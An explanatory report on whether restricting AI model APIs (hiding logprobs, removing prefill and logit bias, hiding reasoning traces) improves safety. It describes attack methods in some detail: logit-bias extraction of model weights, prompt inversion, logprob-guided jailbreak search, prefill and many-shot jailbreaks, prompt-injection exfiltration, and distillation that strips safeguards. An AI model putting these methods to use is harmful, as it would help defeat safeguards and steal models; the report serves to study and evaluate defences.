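# Restricting the interfaces of deployed AI models as a safety measure

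## What is a narrowed interface, and how could it make a model safer?

The companies that build the most capable language models mostly keep them on their own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their flagship models, which are the billions of trained numbers that make up each model. They sell access through an API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests and receive replies. Whoever runs the API decides how much text a request can contain, which settings it can include, what the API returns besides the answer, and which outside actions the model can start.

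Providers have used this power to restrict interfaces as well as to extend them. They have withdrawn settings, hidden parts of the output and closed features that earlier models offered. Each restriction may hinder attackers, but it usually hinders honest developers too. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the feature did.

### One request, from prompt to tool call

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant on a rented model, and a customer types "Where is my order?" The shop's software, called the caller, sends the model the question, the shop's own instructions, the earlier messages of the conversation and perhaps some documents. All of this has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Claude Fable 5.2, launched in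 November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

The model then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, which many APIs let the caller set. If the only candidates for the first word of the reply are "Your", "Let" and "Sorry", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, "Your" rises to 87% and "Sorry" falls below 2%. The provider's software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

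Callers have had several ways to control or observe this step. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main API call, lists a temperature setting that runs from 0 to 2. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. At 0.9 it would exclude "Sorry", because the other two words already cover 91% of the probability. Callers can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their logprobs (the logarithms of their probabilities). Some APIs have also offered logit bias, which adds a number to the scores of tokens the caller chooses. Adding 2 to the logit of "Sorry" would raise its probability from 9% to 42%. Not every model accepts every setting, and *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference for an older request format, says that support differs most for its newer reasoning models.

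A caller can also shape the reply more directly. With prefill, the caller writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the caller asks a multiple-choice question and begins the answer with "The best answer is (", so the next token is almost certain to be a letter. With structured output, the caller supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and values the reply must contain, and the software can block every token that would violate it. Many models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. OpenAI can return this reasoning trace in encrypted form, so the caller can send it back in a later turn but not read it.

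The shop's assistant still has no way to look up where the parcel is. To give it one, the caller includes tool definitions, which describe the actions the model may call and the arguments each one accepts. The model writes a call to the shop's order lookup with an order number, the shop's software runs the lookup, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The provider runs other tools, such as web search. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments in their own code before running a call, because a model sometimes produces arguments that are not in the definition.

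All these choices last for one request, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. The caller uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model further on them, and the caller's later requests go to that copy. The copy stays on the provider's servers, but its weights differ from those the provider tested.

### Where the definition draws the line

An interface restriction limits what any caller can send, see, set, change or trigger. Unlike most other safety measures, it applies regardless of the request's content. If a provider removes a setting, for example, neither a shop asking about parcels nor a criminal asking about explosives can use it.

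| Measure | What it acts on | Does the content matter? | Does the caller's identity matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface restriction | Features of the request or the reply | No | No |
| Refusal training | The model's own behaviour | Yes | Usually not |
| Content filter | Text on its way in or out | Yes | Usually not |
| Identity check | Access to an account, model or feature | No | Yes |
| Rate limit | Volume of use over time | No | Often |
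| Secrecy of weights | The model file | No | No |

Of the measures outside the definition, rate limits come closest to counting as a narrowed interface, since they also apply regardless of what a request contains. They are excluded because they limit how often a caller can make requests but don't change what the caller can see or set in each one. This exclusion is mostly a convention. A quota may well matter more than removing any setting when an attack needs millions of replies.

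Narrowing the interface can make a model safer only if the weights are secret. People who run a model on their own machines can read every logit, write any opening for its reply and retrain it, so limits on an API do not restrict them.

Two cases don't fit the definition neatly. In the first, a provider returns logprobs to approved researchers and nobody else, so the restriction no longer applies to "any caller", strictly speaking. It makes sense to treat this arrangement as two measures. Withholding logprobs from everyone without approval, whatever they ask, is an interface restriction, and the approval procedure is an identity check that allows exceptions. The distinction matters because attackers defeat the two measures in different ways. They get around the restriction by finding a method that needs no logprobs, and around the check by lying on a form or stealing a key.

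Some offers to vetted customers are harder to classify. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification programmes, while Fable 5.2, which has the same capabilities, is on general sale. This is an identity check, because it controls access to a whole model. OpenAI's request format has a field for cybersecurity access programmes, with a standard level and two special ones. The standard level is an interface restriction with an exemption if a special level unlocks a new feature, but not if the special level only loosens a filter.

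The other case that is hard to classify is a filter that rejects some schemas. An API might reject any schema with too many nested layers, or it might scan the field names for signs of a weapons recipe. To tell these apart, one can replace the words in the schema with harmless ones and keep its structure. If the API still rejects the schema, the rule concerns form and is an interface restriction. If the API now accepts it, the rule is a content filter applied to the schema.

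### What attackers want from the interface

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is either the API caller or someone typing into the caller's product. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model obeys them when an assistant reads that text for an innocent user. This attacker may have no access to the API. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when a rival does it to another company's model against the terms of service, and also a safety problem if the copy has the original's abilities without its refusals.

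A restriction can hinder such attacks by removing information. Much jailbreaking is trial and error, in which the attacker changes the prompt, checks whether the model has come closer to complying, and keeps the change if it has. Logprobs let the attacker measure this progress, because they show the probability of a compliant opening rising long before the model produces one. Without them, the attacker sees only repeated refusals and learns far less from each attempt.

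Other attacks depend on a control that the provider can remove, such as prefill, which lets the caller write the start of the model's answer. A model that would have refused a request may comply if its answer already begins with a willing sentence. If the API rejects requests that contain a prefill, the attacker has to get the model to write that sentence itself.

A jailbreak can work by filling the context window with many examples of an assistant giving harmful answers, until the model continues the pattern. A cap on input length limits how many examples fit. Current windows of a million tokens leave ample room for this attack, so a provider would have to choose a lower cap, which would also restrict customers with long documents.

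Finally, a provider can assume that the attack will succeed and limit the damage. Anthropic changed the web fetch tool of its managed agents in this way on 7 October 2026. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to put a customer's private data into a web address and visit it, which would deliver the data to the site's owner. Even if the model obeys, the tool returns an error because the address appears only in the model's own output, and the data isn't sent. The rule passes the test for an interface restriction because it depends on where an address came from, regardless of its subject. Anthropic says the change reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't claim that it eliminates the risk.

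Limiting the damage, for example with a tool that cannot open a made-up address, gives the same protection however the hidden instruction got past the model. Hiding logprobs, dropping prefill and capping the input work only against attackers who need what the provider removed. But limiting the damage protects only against harm done through tools. If the harm is in the text of the answer, as with weapons advice, there is no later step at which to stop it.

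### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, which predates most interface restrictions, Shevlane (2022) argued that AI developers had framed their debate too narrowly by asking which models and code to publish. A model file is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. Publishing the file gives people both, while an API lets them use the model without being able to copy or inspect the file.

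Shevlane thought it hopeless to publish most of a model and hold back the dangerous part when the technology has both good and bad uses, because no amount of disclosure leaves a user able to do only the good things. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had the full chatbot, and the rest got no text at all. An API also lets a developer withdraw a feature that turns out to be harmful, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

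Shevlane distinguished use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by altering or copying the model. Interface restrictions can serve either purpose, though in 2022 they played a small part. His main example was the API for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, where OpenAI relied chiefly on rules and supervision. It classed uses as generally safe, forbidden or to be judged case by case, required approval for applications, and could cut off customers who broke the rules. Shevlane suggested query quotas to guard against copying. Fine-tuning of GPT-3 was still a plan when he wrote, and he proposed that developers vet each modification.

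Shevlane wanted APIs to do more, rather than become ever narrower, so that customers could fine-tune models under supervision and outside researchers could study a model's inner workings without receiving the weights. He described structured access as sitting between secrecy and open release, so a provider that removes features from its API moves back towards secrecy.

Shevlane also considered the objection that this approach concentrates power in the hands of AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the decisions they make. He replied in part that open release is not democratic in the political sense, because it leaves each user free to use the model but gives nobody a say over how others use it. That seems right, but it does not show that the companies will decide well. Shevlane did not claim that it did, and he looked to governments or independent bodies to set standards for access.

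### What official guidance asks of providers

Official bodies have since begun to set such standards, though in general terms. The European Union's main text is a voluntary code for companies that must comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, and others must do so in other ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing them.

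The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, applies only to providers of the most advanced models. These providers commit to safety measures that hold up "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The chapter lists eight kinds of measure as examples, including filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and opening the API to vetted users first. The list does not include hiding logprobs, withholding prefill or capping context. A provider could presumably count these restrictions towards its commitment, but it would have to show that they work.

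Under the chapter's security rules, signatories also harden interfaces that have access to unreleased weights, so that the weights cannot leak through them. The suggested method is to limit the rate of output, which is a rate limit as defined in the table above. But under the same chapter, company staff and independent outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities should get adequate access to it, including logits and reasoning traces where appropriate.

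American guidance comes closer to naming particular features, but it has less force. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of a set of voluntary guidelines. NIST, the institute's parent agency, accepted comments until 15 March 2025, according to its notice *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and appears never to have issued a final version. The draft advises developers to consider limiting high-risk features to users who are less likely to misuse them. It also suggests considering when fine-tuning through an API is appropriate, since customers can use fine-tuning to train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often.

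Two further pieces of the institute's advice apply to every restriction, including those it doesn't name. It warns that safeguards vary widely in effect, that developers should rely on them only where there is evidence that they work, and that some reduce transparency and researcher access. It also suggests that red teams, testers who play the attacker, try each level of access in turn and find the lowest one at which they can still reach their goal. This is close to a method for judging a narrowed interface. If the testers succeed with plain text in and plain text out, removing logprobs or prefill has not stopped that attack, although it may have made it slower or more expensive.

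### Why the provider's reason matters

A provider may remove a setting because attackers use it. It may also do so because few customers use the setting and engineers have to test it on every new model, because it slows the servers down, or because a competitor was learning too much from the output. In each case, users see only that a request that used to work now returns an error. A provider can also have several motives at once. Shevlane recorded that OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

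In its release notes for 7 October 2026, Anthropic gave the risk of data theft as the reason for its web fetch rule. The same day, it launched Claude Haiku 5.5 and warned, without giving a reason, that prefill and the sampling settings "can each return a 400 error", the standard code for an invalid request. It also gave no reason in a similar notice about sampling settings on the larger Claude Opus 4.8. Safety is a plausible motive for restricting prefill, but there is at least one other possible explanation for restricting the sampling settings. In November, Anthropic announced that text from some models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical mark of its origin, and that on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the mark may be missing when a caller changes those settings. Watermarking or simplicity may have played a part, but the motive can't be determined from the notes.

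A setting removed to save money is as unavailable to a jailbreaker as one removed for safety, but the motive for a restriction changes what counts as success. If a company hides reasoning traces to hold off competitors, the measure has worked once they fall behind, even if dangerous requests are no harder to make. The motive also affects how long the restriction will last and who can get an exemption. A provider worried about misuse has reason to restore access to logprobs for a vetted safety researcher, while one worried about copying may regard that access as a leak.

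## What do token probabilities reveal, and what does hiding them prevent?

An API that returns logprobs shows the caller part of the calculation behind each word. In early 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this could expose part of the model itself. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after hearing from Carlini's team. Both teams also calculated the attack's cost with and without logprobs, which quantifies the effect of hiding them.

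### From scores to probabilities

Softmax is the name of the formula, given in the previous section, that turns logits into probabilities. An API that returns logprobs reports its logarithm. At temperature 1, with z(i) again standing for the logit of token i, that is:

log p(i) = z(i) − log Σ exp(z(j))

The last term is the same for every token at a given position, so each logprob is the token's logit minus a shared constant. Subtracting one logprob from another cancels the constant and gives the exact difference between the two logits. Softmax removes only the logits' overall level, since adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. A full set of logprobs is therefore as useful as a full set of logits for nearly every purpose.

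Carlini's team knew of no commercial API that returned the full set of token probabilities. Callers usually get a top-k list, which contains the k most likely tokens with their logprobs. OpenAI's list held five tokens at the time, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 for a model such as GPT-4.

Logit bias controls what the model writes, and it also lets a caller choose which tokens reach the top-k list by raising their scores. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes ban a token or force it.

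### Why logits give away a model's width

By its last step, a language model has condensed the whole prompt into a single list of numbers, the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, with one row for each token in its vocabulary, to produce the logits. The length of the hidden vector is the model's width. Larger models tend to be wider, which is one reason companies keep the width secret. The width is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Meta's early Llama models, which were released openly, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

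Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Each token's logit is the first number in its row times the first hidden number, plus the second number in its row times the second hidden number.

| Token | Row of the matrix | Prompt A, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt C, hidden vector (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
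| Let | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Sorry | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The | (2, −1) | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Hi | (−1, 2) | −1 | 5 | −6 |

An attacker who can read logits sees the five numbers under each prompt, but not the matrix or the hidden vectors. The column for C is the column for A minus the column for B, and the column for any further prompt will also be a mixture of A and B, because the model computes all five logits from only two hidden numbers. Five unconstrained numbers could vary in five independent ways, so an attacker who finds only two independent columns, however many prompts they try, can conclude that the model's width is two.

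The attacker also gets most of the matrix. Columns A and B together form a five-by-two table, which equals the true matrix multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. A model that used this table as its last layer, with its hidden vectors adjusted to match, would produce exactly the same logits as the original, so no number of requests could tell the two apart. Carlini's team proved that for ordinary language models, nobody can work out the unknown two-by-two matrix by reading logits.

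Real models round their numbers, so a column that should be an exact mixture of earlier ones is always slightly off. To handle this, both teams used singular values, which measure how much each extra independent direction contributes and drop sharply past the model's true width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. They were within one of the right answer on five of six open-weight models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

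### What the researchers took

The method needs full columns of logits, but OpenAI's API returned only five logprobs at a time. Logit bias made it possible to recover the rest. Suppose the toy model's API returns only the top two tokens. For prompt A, it returns "The" at −0.42 and "Sorry" at −1.42, but not "Hi", which has a probability of about 1 in 600. The attacker adds 10 to the logit of "Hi" and repeats the request. Now "Hi" is at −0.03 and "The" is at −4.03, so "Hi" is 4 above "The". Without the added 10, "Hi" would be 6 below "The", which matches their logits of −1 and 5 in the table. Repeating this for every token rebuilds the column. With five logprobs per reply, one serves as the reference and the other four are new, so each request recovers four logits.

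OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that every width was right.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

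Extracting the last layers of ada and babbage cost $16 in total. After the researchers accounted for the unknown mixing, their copies were nearly identical to the originals. They did not extract the last layers of the bigger models. They withheld the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request, and they deleted the data.

The attack recovered nothing below the last layer. It depends on a single matrix multiplication, and the non-linear steps in earlier layers break it. The researchers saw no obvious way around this and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. They left open whether such theft is a greater threat than distillation, which copies a model's behaviour without extracting its weights. The leak looks minor for safety, since nobody can run, retrain or jailbreak a model with its last layer alone. It mattered more as commercial intelligence and because it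 showed that outsiders could recover some of a model's private weights.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the measurement up. From that width they guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, a number OpenAI has not confirmed. Many models have widths that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 at 1,536 and two Llama models at 5,120 and 6,656.

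Their more useful finding was that once an attacker has enough columns, a few logits determine all the others. In the toy model, the logit of "Sorry" is always the sum of those for "Your" and "Let". For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, the team estimated that this reduces the number of requests needed for one full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. Collecting the columns takes many requests, but one person can do it and publish them for everyone. The team thought the benefits of these findings outweighed the harm, mainly because outsiders could use them to audit providers, for example by detecting unannounced changes to a model.

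### What the fixes did to the price

Carlini's team notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to the researchers' post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that use logprobs and logit bias together. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped callers from combining logprobs with a setting called echo, a combination that had returned logprobs for every position in the prompt at once.

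This made the attack more expensive but did not stop it. A caller who can set a bias but cannot see logprobs can raise a token's score until the model outputs that token. The smallest bias that works reveals how far the token's score was below the top token's.

| What the API allows | Requests per logit | Precision of the result, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Top-five logprobs and logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
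| Top logprob only, and a bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias alone, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Logit bias alone, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

By these figures from Carlini and colleagues, the best attack without logprobs needs about 15 times as many requests as the best attack with them. They estimate that it costs about ten times as much overall. Finlayson's team estimated that an attack on a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without, but the second figure is for a slower method. A company that wants to know a rival's architecture could afford either sum. The shortcut lowers the cost further for anyone who starts from published groundwork.

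Withdrawing logit bias would have been more effective against this attack than hiding logprobs, and providers could still have returned a top-k list. Anthropic, which never offered logit bias, was never vulnerable, and Finlayson's team knew of no way to rebuild full outputs without it. Logit bias also has legitimate uses, such as steering a reply towards permitted words. Carlini's team suggested replacing it with a plain list of banned tokens, which would keep some of those uses and still block the attack.

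They also described defences that don't reduce what callers receive. For example, a provider can add random dimensions to the last step so that the model looks wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

Carlini and colleagues warned that the temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits over a long series of requests. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for 21 July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for both settings. Google gave no reason, and this may well be unrelated to the warning.

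### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many products put hidden instructions before the user's message. Suppose an online shop tells its assistant not to mention a rival. The assistant may answer a question about a parcel the same way with or without that instruction, but the instruction lowers the probability of the rival's name and slightly changes thousands of other probabilities. The full list of probabilities preserves this information, nearly all of which is lost if the user sees only the answer's text.

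In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the target model's token probabilities. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), small neural networks convert blocks of log probabilities into a form that a text model can read, and the text model then reconstructs the prompt. With Llama-2 7B as the target, the method recovered 27% of prompts word for word. Many other reconstructions came close, and the average score on a standard measure of overlap between the recovered and true tokens was 78 out of 100. Morris and Zhao also studied narrower access, including top-k lists and plain text, and found that an attacker who makes enough requests can rebuild the probabilities and then use the same method.

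*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) later strengthened the attack by using the probabilities at several successive positions in the reply instead of one. That would normally be far too much data, but because of the low-rank property, a list of 100,000 probabilities contains no more independent numbers than the model's width, so the researchers could compress it without losing information. Their method recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one test the rate rose from 17% to 60%.

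Attackers can also recover hidden prompts without probabilities. The survey describes a method called output2prompt, which compares several ordinary replies produced under the same hidden prompt and reconstructs text that closely matches it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also works from text alone, but its attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, which rules out closed models. Close-match and exact-match results aren't directly comparable, so these studies don't give a precise figure for how much hiding logprobs protects prompts. They do show that a company shouldn't rely on hiding logprobs to keep a prompt secret, or put passwords or customer details in one, whatever its API returns.

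### Guiding a search for jailbreaks

Token probabilities also make automated jailbreaking more efficient. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a word that signals compliance once in 100,000 tries, and a small change to the prompt doubles that to once in 50,000. An attacker who sees only text would need about a million replies to each version to be fairly sure that the change had helped, while one who sees the word's logprob needs only one request for each version, because the logprob rises from −11.5 to −10.8. This makes it practical for a program to test thousands of changes.

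This search works only if the word that signals compliance is among the 20 most likely, because the attacker can't see the probabilities of other words. A model that refuses firmly may push the word below that cutoff. The attacker could then use logit bias to raise it back into the top 20, the same method used to recover the columns of logits. Google and OpenAI limited the combined use of logit bias and token probabilities because of model theft, but those limits also hinder this search.

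Hiding logprobs helps most at the start of such a search, when the model almost never complies and its replies all look alike. Once a prompt succeeds one time in 50, the attacker can send it 50 times or more. So the restriction should make it harder to find a first working prompt against a well-trained model, but do little for a model that already complies occasionally. We can't infer from this arithmetic how often a real search succeeds.

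### Which models still return logprobs

The three large providers have mostly stopped returning logprobs on their newest models. OpenAI returns them only when the model answers without reasoning first. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 and 6.1 models, tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Some models lack that option, so they never return logprobs.

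| Models | Do they return logprobs? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by a developer's account |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | No |

Google promoted logprobs as a new feature on one of its platforms in July 2025, but reversed its position within about a year. A developer reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had begun to fail that day. In a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that it was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no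 reason. An older copy of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offers logprobs for up to 20 tokens, while a later Japanese version has no such section.

Anthropic's guide for customers bringing over software written for OpenAI's API, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, marks the logprob and logit bias fields as "Ignored". A request that uses these fields still goes through, but the reply contains no probabilities.

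Only the 2024 limits on combining logprobs with logit bias have a documented security reason. Providers may hide reasoning models' logprobs for a reason unrelated to security, which is that they would mislead many of the developers who asked for them. A model that has spent a page working out that the answer is "Neutral" will then write "Neutral" with a probability close to 100%. That probability reflects how well the word follows from the hidden reasoning, and is a poor guide to whether another run would have reached a different answer. Providers may also want to hinder distillation, because a rival can train a copy on probabilities as well as on text, and the copy then learns more from each reply.

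Token probabilities may sometimes be unavailable without any policy to hide them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and 5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen word, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a general server error. One developer later found that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives while its smaller version still failed. This looks like a fault, although for a while nobody outside OpenAI could tell it from a restriction.

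### What developers lose

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, shows how developers can use log probabilities (logprobs). In one example, a model labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. It picks "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, or about 98%, and gives "Positive" less than 1%. A developer can accept only labels above a threshold, such as 90%, and pass the rest to a person. A narrow gap between the two leading answers also indicates a doubtful case.

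Dong also averages an answer's logprobs to judge how well the supplied documents support it. This average was highest when the documents were relevant. But the demonstration used three scenarios and an invented set of documents, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

Hiding token probabilities also makes it harder to rank results. A search tool can ask a model whether each of 50 documents answers a question and sort them by the probability of "yes". Without these probabilities, the tool may get "yes" for 20 documents, with nothing in the answers to rank them by.

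Developers noticed the loss at once. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini asked for another way to score confidence. Another reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that logprobs came back empty whenever structured output was on. Losing that combination is inconvenient because a classifier usually needs a fixed set of labels, and Dong's restaurant example relies on both logprobs and structured output.

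A developer who can't see token probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Estimating a probability near 90% to within three percentage points takes about 400 replies, where one used to be enough. With a reasoning model, the developer also pays for the hidden reasoning in each reply. Some OpenAI models still provide token probabilities when reasoning is switched off, as do older models such as GPT-4o, but either option means giving up some of what the newer models can do.

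## Does hiding a model's reasoning stop others from copying it?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge callers for those tokens but hide most of the text. Providers have said little about why they dropped logprobs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have explained this restriction at length. They want to stop other companies from training models on the reasoning, and they call that a safety measure.

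### What callers receive instead

Some callers see a short summary of the model's reasoning, and others see only the answer. A summary leaves out most of the reasoning. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered original traces that were about five times as long as the summaries.

Many APIs, like OpenAI's, also return the full trace in encrypted form, because the model needs it later. Suppose the online shop's assistant gets a complaint about a missing parcel. It reasons for a page, decides to look up the order, and stops while the shop's software runs the lookup. The software usually resends the whole conversation with every request. If it sent the lookup result without the earlier reasoning, the model would have to work everything out again.

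So the shop stores the encrypted reasoning, a long string of meaningless characters, and sends it back with the next request. The provider's servers then decrypt it for the model.

A caller can't read the encrypted block without the key, but the model can, and the caller writes much of the model's instructions, so the caller may be able to get the model to reveal what the block contains. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "only ever semi-hidden". A provider could keep the traces on its own servers, which would leave callers nothing to copy, but customers with strict privacy rules may not want the provider to store their conversations.

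### The safety argument, step by step

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the industry's version of the argument. The forum, a body that represents leading AI companies, warns that copying a model's core abilities without its safety measures raises the risk of misuse, and calls reasoning traces a prime target. Written out in full, the case for hiding them has three premises:

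1. A student model learns more from a teacher's reasoning traces than from what callers can otherwise see.
2. What it learns includes dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems.
3. It does not pick up the teacher's safeguards along the way.

If all three hold, hiding the traces keeps some dangerous abilities out of models that would use them without restraint.

### Do traces teach more?

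There is a simple reason to expect so. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual method of distillation, training adjusts the student to make the teacher's text more probable. It reduces this quantity:

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(t)

Here q(t) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token at position t, given everything before it, and N is the number of tokens. If the teacher has found a bug in a program, its answer might be a corrected line of 20 tokens. Its reasoning trace might be 5,000 tokens long and would include the guesses it tested and its reasons for rejecting them. A student trained only on the answer gets the corrected line without the steps that led to it, so it has to learn its own way of reaching the answer.

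In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well smaller models can learn from a larger model's worked solutions. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 solutions, filtered them, and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them. The smaller models did not need reinforcement learning. DeepSeek owned R1, so it did not have to take the solutions from another developer.

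The value of hiding reasoning behind an API depends on how much worse a student model does when trained on summaries instead of exact reasoning traces. OpenAI tested this and described the result in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the set-up. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, giving some of them exact traces and others high-level summaries. The students went through supervised fine-tuning and then a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The students given exact traces did better.

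That supports the premise, and it makes the right comparison, because a distiller who can't see the traces can still collect summaries. But O'Shei reports only the direction of the difference, not its size, and a two-point gap would justify much less inconvenience than a thirty-point one. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer.

The main evidence on the other side appeared two months earlier. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of such defences stop too soon, because researchers usually measure the student model straight after distillation, whereas a real company would go on to train it with reinforcement learning. When the team added this step, students taught with data easily available from current APIs improved as much as students taught with full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence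 probably fails if it reveals enough for someone to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

This could happen because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. If a student model fails a problem in all 1,000 attempts, there is nothing to reinforce, but a 2% success rate would provide 20 successful attempts. Training on approximate traces may be enough to raise the student's success rate from zero to 2%. Reinforcement learning can then improve it further, and the quality of the original traces matters less.

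OpenAI's student models also had some reinforcement learning, so the two results are in tension. They are easiest to reconcile if exact traces give a head start that shrinks as reinforcement learning continues. In that case, hiding the traces wouldn't prevent copying, but copiers would need more reinforcement learning to make up the difference. That may still matter, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

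### Does the student become dangerous?

A developer distilling another model can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), for example, that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models while developing its own model.

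The premise is most convincing for hacking. OpenAI's experiment concerned defensive security, but finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Anthropic also mentions biology as an area where a distilled model could do serious harm. But when it exposed three distillation campaigns in February, the targets it listed were mostly coding, tool use and general reasoning, and none was biological.

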